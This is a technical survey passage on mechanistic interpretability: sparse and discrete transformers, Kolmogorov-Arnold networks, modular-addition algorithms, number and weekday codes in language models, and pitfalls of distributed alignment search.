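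The benchmark also favours the method. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's standard operations can't express as a formula of fixed size, such as recognising palindromes. On tasks with whole numbers or bits, the Discrete Transformer solved none that MIPS had failed to solve, and it narrowly missed binary addition, which MIPS had solved. Its advantage is on tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, where MIPS doesn't apply.

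Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some expressive power for readability. A computation that gathers information from many positions, or carries a state along the sequence, may need more layers as the sequence gets longer. Their main experiments used one or two layers and mostly sequences of ten items. Larger networks also solved the tasks they were tested on but produced longer programs, because several parts learned the same operation. A penalty on the output weights cut one program from 78 lines to 22.

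### Curves in place of weights

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Barez and colleagues include among methods for making networks interpretable by design, restrict the operations a network can use. An ordinary connection multiplies a number by a weight. In these networks, each connection applies its own learned curve $\phi_{ji}$, and each unit adds up the results:

$$h_j=\sum_i\phi_{ji}(x_i)$$

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It shows that on a bounded region such as a cube, any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. Because each one-variable function has only one input, an investigator can plot it and search for a formula that fits the curve, which is the easiest case of symbolic regression.

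Readable curves don't guarantee readable units, however. To multiply two inputs, such a network can use the identity

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14\big((x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2\big)$$

The first layer computes the sum and the difference, and the second layer squares both and subtracts the results. Every curve is a straight line or a parabola, but neither hidden unit computes the product, so the investigator has to combine the formulas to find it, as in the earlier sum-and-difference example. The theorem also doesn't guarantee short formulas, because its curves can be extremely irregular. These networks also need several numbers to describe each curve, while an ordinary connection needs only one weight.

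### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, at every training step, set all but the largest connection weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A unit with so few connections can read from and write to only a few of the channels that carry information between layers, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

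To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and channels, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average activity. The circuit had to give the right token a typical probability of about 86%. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

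The clearest circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. Most of these components' 41 connections do something else.

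Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. The researchers therefore predicted that a long nested list would make the model answer incorrectly, and it did. Correctly predicting an unexpected error supports an explanation more strongly than only fitting the cases used to find it.

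According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted. The explanations are diagrams and written descriptions, not formulas or programs like those that MIPS and the Discrete Transformer produce.

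### How much of a sparse model is readable?

A few clear circuits don't show how much of the whole model people can understand, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule, as Python code, for when the weight matters.

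A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights whose rules reliably passed on new text.

| Model | Training text | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
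| Another sparse model | simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design | simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | general text | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, where sparsity made a clear difference. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

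The circuits may be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the corresponding real task of choosing "he" or "she". Since the search can find a circuit for a task the model never learned, the circuits it finds for real tasks may not be the ones the model uses.

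In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori used only sentences with one man and one woman to search for circuits. A circuit could therefore succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must have relied largely on the first name. Many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on these sentences.

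Drori blames the method used to find circuits, not sparse training. He also set deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages, which he thinks may give more faithful but larger circuits. Gao and colleagues checked that deleting only the circuit severely damages performance, but a circuit can pass that test and still work differently once the rest of the network is removed.

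### Explaining a different network

Even a perfect explanation of a sparse model or a Discrete Transformer does not explain the ordinary network it replaces. This objection applies less to MIPS, which imposes no separate slots for variables and analyzes the hidden state of a network after training. But MIPS selects the smallest network that works, and a larger one might solve the task differently.

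Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how much a network's design can affect its method. When a Discrete Transformer had to find the larger of the last two numbers, $a$ and $b$, it normally used its arithmetic blocks to compute $b+\max(0,\,a-b)$. After the researchers removed the blocks, it learned an attention head that copied the larger number. In a simulation of a spring, where $x_t$ is the input and $y_t$ the position, it normally used the first of these rules:

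$$y_t=y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}+x_t,\qquad y_t=-y_{t-3}+x_t+x_{t-1}$$

When Zhang and colleagues hid the two most recent positions, the network learned the second algorithm, which follows from applying the first twice. They present this as a way to control which algorithm a network learns. It also means that a constrained network's program is weak evidence about how an unconstrained network does the same task.

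Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense language models compute things in similar ways. Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar ability also made errors on long nested lists. Averaging over brackets would produce these errors, but other methods of counting could also fail on long lists. Sparse and dense models had difficulty predicting largely the same tokens, but that may only be because some text is harder to predict.

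The researchers also trained a sparse model together with a dense one, using "bridges" that translate between the two models' activity at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model stores the type of quotation mark in a form that a linear map can change, but not that it computes the type the way the sparse model does. The researchers had also explicitly trained the two models to match.

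One reply to the objection is that a readable replacement may be all anyone needs. If the aim is a correct program for adding binary numbers, it doesn't matter how another network adds them. Michaud and colleagues used a formal verification tool to prove that their extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing could not establish for the original network. The reply is strongest when the replacement does the job as well as the original without unacceptable drawbacks. It doesn't help someone who needs to know why a particular network made a decision.

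Cost is also an obstacle for large language models. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to build an interpretable frontier model this way. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train a new model is a downside the team accepts to get clean circuits. The researchers propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger models. They also suggest training bridged sparse models for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, though the explanation would be only as reliable as the bridges.

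## Formulas for a whole population

Researchers can also leave the code distributed and look for coordinates in which a short formula describes the whole population. They have tested this approach most thoroughly on small networks that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP units to add with a modulus of 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and it learned to add the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

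The researchers then worked out its algorithm. The network places each number $a$ on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number has the angle $\omega_k a$, where $\omega_k=2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention heads and units combine the two inputs according to the identities

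$$\cos\omega_k(a+b)=\cos\omega_ka\cos\omega_kb-\sin\omega_ka\sin\omega_kb$$

$$\sin\omega_k(a+b)=\sin\omega_ka\cos\omega_kb+\cos\omega_ka\sin\omega_kb$$

The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum at the correct answer. One frequency would not be enough. At frequency 14, a step of 8 is almost a full turn, so an answer 8 too high would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5, the answer 8 too high scores 1.4, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

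The formula has only five adjustable weights $\alpha_k$, yet it accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores.

The individual units are not disordered. For 433 of the 512, a formula that uses one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. But each of these formulas can have up to 15 terms, made from the cosines and sines of $a$ and $b$ and their products, and it doesn't isolate $a+b$. The sum appears only in weighted combinations of units. The output weights read almost entirely from ten directions, two for each frequency. Along one of them the activity is roughly

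$$44.6\cos\omega_{14}a\cos\omega_{14}b-43.6\sin\omega_{14}a\sin\omega_{14}b$$

which is close to $44.1\cos\omega_{14}(a+b)$. In each of the ten directions, a single term of this kind explains between 93% and 98% of the variance.

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by changing the network. The loss in the table is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

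| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 units with their own formulas | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the terms for $a+b$ in the units' activity | $5.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace the scores with the five-term formula | $4.7\times10^{-8}$ |

The network needs these ten directions and almost nothing else. Several replacements perform better than the original, so the formula describes a simplified version of the network that omits some details that slightly hurt performance.

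The formula also helped explain the sudden improvement during training. The researchers took versions of the network from earlier in training and kept only the five frequencies in their scores. Measured this way, performance on the unseen pairs began to improve well before the full network's did. The network had been learning the algorithm gradually while it still relied on memorised answers.

### A rival algorithm

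Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can also add on a circle with a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza. They called the algorithm above the Clock. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, whereas the Pizza averages the two points on the circle and finds which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), which lies in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock, which is the correct answer for 10 + 3. The doubling is necessary because the midpoint lies either at half the total angle or directly opposite it. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is never more than 0.17 away from $\cos 2t$. Units that replace negative numbers with zero can compute absolute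 values, because $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the answers are 2 and 12. The Pizza's scores therefore contain an extra factor that shrinks as the two inputs move apart:

$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$$

Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, so no two numbers sit exactly opposite each other on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Using several circles compensates for this. One network was 33% accurate when the researchers kept only one circle and 91% accurate when they kept three. In that network, which had fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. Networks with ordinary attention behaved more like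 the Clock. Strengthening the attention also made networks more like the Clock, while widening them made them more like the Pizza.

A good fit to one of the formulas is therefore weak evidence unless the investigator also tries the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) makes the same point with artificial data, where terms suited to the Clock explain 81% of the variance in pure Pizza data and terms suited to the Pizza explain 81% in pure Clock data. A better test is to add the other formula's terms and see how much the fit improves. Adding Pizza terms to the Clock terms raised the explained variance by 19 percentage points for artificial Pizza data, but by at most 0.12 points for the trained networks in that study.

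Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained placed the numbers on clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not decode.

### How the units combine

Three idealised units are enough to show how a short formula can emerge from a population. Write $\theta_a=\omega_k a$ for the angle of $a$, and likewise for $b$ and $c$. Each unit has its own phase $\varphi$, adds two shifted cosines and squares the result. It then contributes to the score of $c$ with a weight that depends on twice its phase:

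$$\big(\cos(\theta_a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta_b+\varphi)\big)^2\cos(\theta_c+2\varphi)$$

For phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the three contributions add up to exactly

$$3\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

This is the Pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. Each unit also produces terms unrelated to the answer, but these cancel in the sum. For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, one unit contributes 0.217 to the correct answer, one contributes 0 and one contributes −0.016, which counts slightly against it.

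Real networks usually replace negative numbers with zero instead of squaring, but their phases follow the same rule. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that the phase of a unit's output weights equals the sum of its two input phases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the result as a majority vote, in which each unit is biased by its own frequency and phase, but these biases largely cancel across units.

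The population is even simpler before the units apply their nonlinear function, because

$$\cos(\theta_a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta_b+\varphi)=\cos\varphi\,(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)-\sin\varphi\,(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)$$

All units that share a frequency are weighted sums of the same two coordinates, which are twice those of the midpoint that the Pizza uses. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found that two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in such a group of units, for both a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had trained.

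They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm. Their result is strong evidence against the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, because in that version the attention heads would already place the sum on a circle, so the units would not receive midpoints. It is weaker evidence that the complete networks are the same, because later steps could still process the midpoints differently, and the scores of Zhong's two networks depended on $a-b$ to very different degrees.

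*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a more general description. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, such as numbers 8 apart at frequency 14. Only the correct answer is in every frequency's group.

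This description predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that, for a modulus of $n$, about $\log n$ random frequencies are enough to separate the correct answer from the rest. For a modulus of 113, six frequencies give the correct answer a lead of at least a tenth of its score, with 90% probability. For a modulus ten times as large, eight frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. However, the description omits the details that distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, so it can't predict which pairs will be difficult for a particular network.

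### A poor choice of coordinates

The same method can make an orderly network look complicated in the wrong coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime appeared to use nearly every frequency only because the numbers were arranged in their usual order.

With a modulus of 7, the successive powers of 3, starting from $3^0$, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplication therefore becomes addition of exponents, with a modulus of 6. Once the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network's representation uses only a few frequencies, and its units fall into clear groups.

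The new order comes from the mathematics of multiplication and would be the same for any network, so the researchers could not have adjusted it to make a particular network look simple. There is rarely such a natural choice of order for language models.

### Circles, helices and curves in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for features that need several dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A location could split into latitude and longitude, which could be independent, and a dog-breed feature could split into breeds, which would usually be active one at a time. A circle of weekdays can't be split in either way.

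Engels and colleagues found these circles by grouping sparse autoencoder entries with similar directions. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. To test whether the models used the circle, the researchers replaced the activity in the circle with the activity for another day, and the answers changed accordingly.

The circle's shape doesn't show that every point on it has a meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activity of Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle in equal steps, starting in an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the circle consisted of seven separate states.

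Engels and colleagues reported that the time of day shifts a weekday's position towards the day before or after. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated words such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activity along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. For this model, a seven-entry table is therefore a more faithful description than a formula with a continuous angle.

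Numbers have a richer code. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models store a number $a$ on a helix, which combines a line with circles of several periods:

$$\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big)\qquad\text{with } T=2,\ 5,\ 10 \text{ and } 100$$

For example, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. In a causal test, the researchers calculated a number's activity from the fitted helix and inserted it into the model while it worked on a different sum. This recovered much of the effect of inserting the model's real activity for that number. They concluded that the models add with the Clock algorithm.

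The line alone would be enough for addition, so Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles improve accuracy. If a line of length 2 holds the numbers from 0 to 100, consecutive numbers are only 0.02 apart. On a circle of the same width with period 10, they are 0.62 apart, so noise is less likely to confuse them. Preliminary results suggested that one of the models, GPT-J, would be much less accurate if it used only the line.

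A third code tracks the length of a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads then twist this curve to estimate how much room is left.

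A twist can measure the difference between two numbers stored on a circle. If the model stores the current character count $i$ and the line width $w$ as points on a unit circle at angles $\omega i$ and $\omega w$, their dot product is $\cos\omega(w-i)$. Rotating the count's point by $\omega\delta$ changes this to $\cos\omega(w-i-\delta)$, which is highest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain.

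The next word fits if it is no longer than the remaining space. Claude stores estimates of these two lengths in perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by intervening on the activity. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, much as optical illusions disrupt people's judgement of length.

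### A formula for atomic nuclei

These examples describe computations that people already understood. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) tried to use a network to learn about a problem that physicists have only partly solved. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons, $Z$, and neutrons, $N$. One property was the binding energy, which is the energy needed to separate a nucleus into its protons and neutrons.

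The five terms in the textbook formula for binding energy represent the nucleus's volume, its surface, the repulsion between protons, the imbalance between protons and neutrons, and the tendency of particles to form pairs. Kitouni and colleagues found similar patterns in the principal components of the network's last hidden layer. One component followed the volume term and another the pairing term. A third had a staircase shape, like a correction from the later theory that particles fill shells.

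The researchers then used PySR to find formulas for the principal components. Two components were enough to preserve most of the prediction. With $A=N+Z$, the combined formula is

$$E=a_1\,(-0.09+10^{-6}Z^2)\,\big[A+2.5\sin(0.25-0.13N+0.2Z)\big]+a_2\,0.97^N+b$$

Its typical error was about 4,600 keV (a unit of energy), compared with 8,000 keV for the textbook formula on the same data. Formulas found directly from the data, without the network, predicted considerably worse with the same number of adjustable constants. The network's coordinates therefore made the search easier, as the force messages did in the particle simulations.

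Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is harder to interpret. Its first part gives each particle about 7,900 keV, minus an amount that grows with the number of protons, which resembles a volume term weakened by repulsion. The sine and the power $0.97^N$ have no obvious physical meaning. The paper prints the constants with too few digits for precise use, since changing 0.09 to 0.091 shifts the prediction for a common lead nucleus by more than 18,000 keV.

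The formula is also only a rough description of the network. The networks typically matched their training data to within tens of keV, so the formula leaves out nearly all the detail that made them accurate. The researchers also fitted $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$ to measured energies rather than to the network's predictions.

### Swapping part of the activity

When nobody knows the coordinates in advance, an investigator can search for them with distributed alignment search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced this method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It starts with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm, including an intermediate quantity that the network should store. The method then has four steps:

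1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Rotate the activity of a layer in both runs and choose a few of the new coordinates.
3. Replace those coordinates in the base run with their values from the source run, undo the rotation, and let the rest of the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the one the algorithm would give if only the intermediate quantity had changed.

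The method repeats this for many pairs and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the outputs agree as often as possible. The investigator then tests the rotation on new pairs.

The rotated code from earlier shows why the rotation matters. Let $h_1=(u-v)/\sqrt2$ and $h_2=(u+v)/\sqrt2$, and suppose the later layers compute $u+10v$. The base input has $u=2$ and $v=5$, which gives 52, and the source input has $u=7$ and $v=1$. If the network stores $u$ separately, replacing only $u$ should give $7+50=57$. Swapping the activity along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives this result. Swapping the unit $h_1$ instead gives 11.5, because it changes both $u$ and $v$.

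A swap tests how the later layers respond, unlike a readout or the gradient test derived earlier. It can therefore distinguish a network that uses $u$ and $v$ from one that uses their sum and difference. With their method, Geiger and colleagues found structure that searches over individual units had missed.

### Swaps through a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warned that a swap can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use the chosen direction. Consider a network that copies its input $x$ to the output through three hidden units:

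$$h=(x,\ 0,\ x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first carries $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second, which would affect the output, is always zero.

Suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 7, and we swap the activity along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The base activity changes from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes $2\cdot2+3=7$. We would expect this result if the direction stored $x$, and the same thing happens for every pair of inputs. Yet the direction doesn't involve the third unit. The swap uses information from the first unit to activate the second, a path the network never uses on its own.

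Two checks expose the problem. The first removes the part of the direction that can't affect the output, which leaves only the second unit. Swapping that unit does nothing, because it is zero in both runs. The other check compares the altered activity with the activity that real inputs produce. In this network, real inputs always leave the second unit at zero, so they could never produce (5, 2, 3).

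Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also reject some explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in real models to how that group trained and evaluated the swaps. The three-unit example shows that the problem can occur, so the disagreement is about how often it does. A successful swap is more convincing if the altered activity looks natural and the direction still works without its inactive part.

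### When the map does the work

A rotation can only rearrange a layer's activity linearly, and some codes are nonlinear. Allowing any invertible map to the new coordinates would accommodate those codes, but it would also make the test almost uninformative. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can match any algorithm to any network. In one experiment, they found perfect agreement between an algorithm for a language task and language models with random weights, which couldn't perform the task.

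The exclusive-or shows how this happens. Let a layer hold two bits, $a$ and $b$, in separate units, and let the later layers compute whether they differ. Someone might claim that the first layer has already computed the exclusive-or, and propose the map

$$(a,\ b)\ \mapsto\ (a\oplus b,\ b)$$

where $a\oplus b$ is the exclusive-or. The map is invertible, and every swap of its first coordinate changes the output as the claim predicts. But the layer contains only the original bits, and the map itself computes the exclusive-or. No rotation of the two units could do this.

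Requiring a linear map prevents this and still accommodates curved codes such as circles and helices, because each lies within a subspace of a few dimensions that a rotation can isolate. However, a linear map will miss a joint code that the network really uses. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

The same problem affects formulas. If the map from the activity to the coordinates can be arbitrarily complicated, the formula can always be short, because the map can compute the concept. A population formula therefore explains a network only if the map is constrained, and an accurate measure of the formula's length has to include the map.

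The account of modular addition meets this standard well. Cosines and sines are a standard choice for sums that wrap around, and the researchers selected only five of 56 possible frequencies. The map from the units to the ten coordinates is linear, and removing those coordinates destroyed the network's ability to add. In a language model, a map found by training has far more freedom. Researchers can check how much of its success comes from that freedom by fitting the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights.
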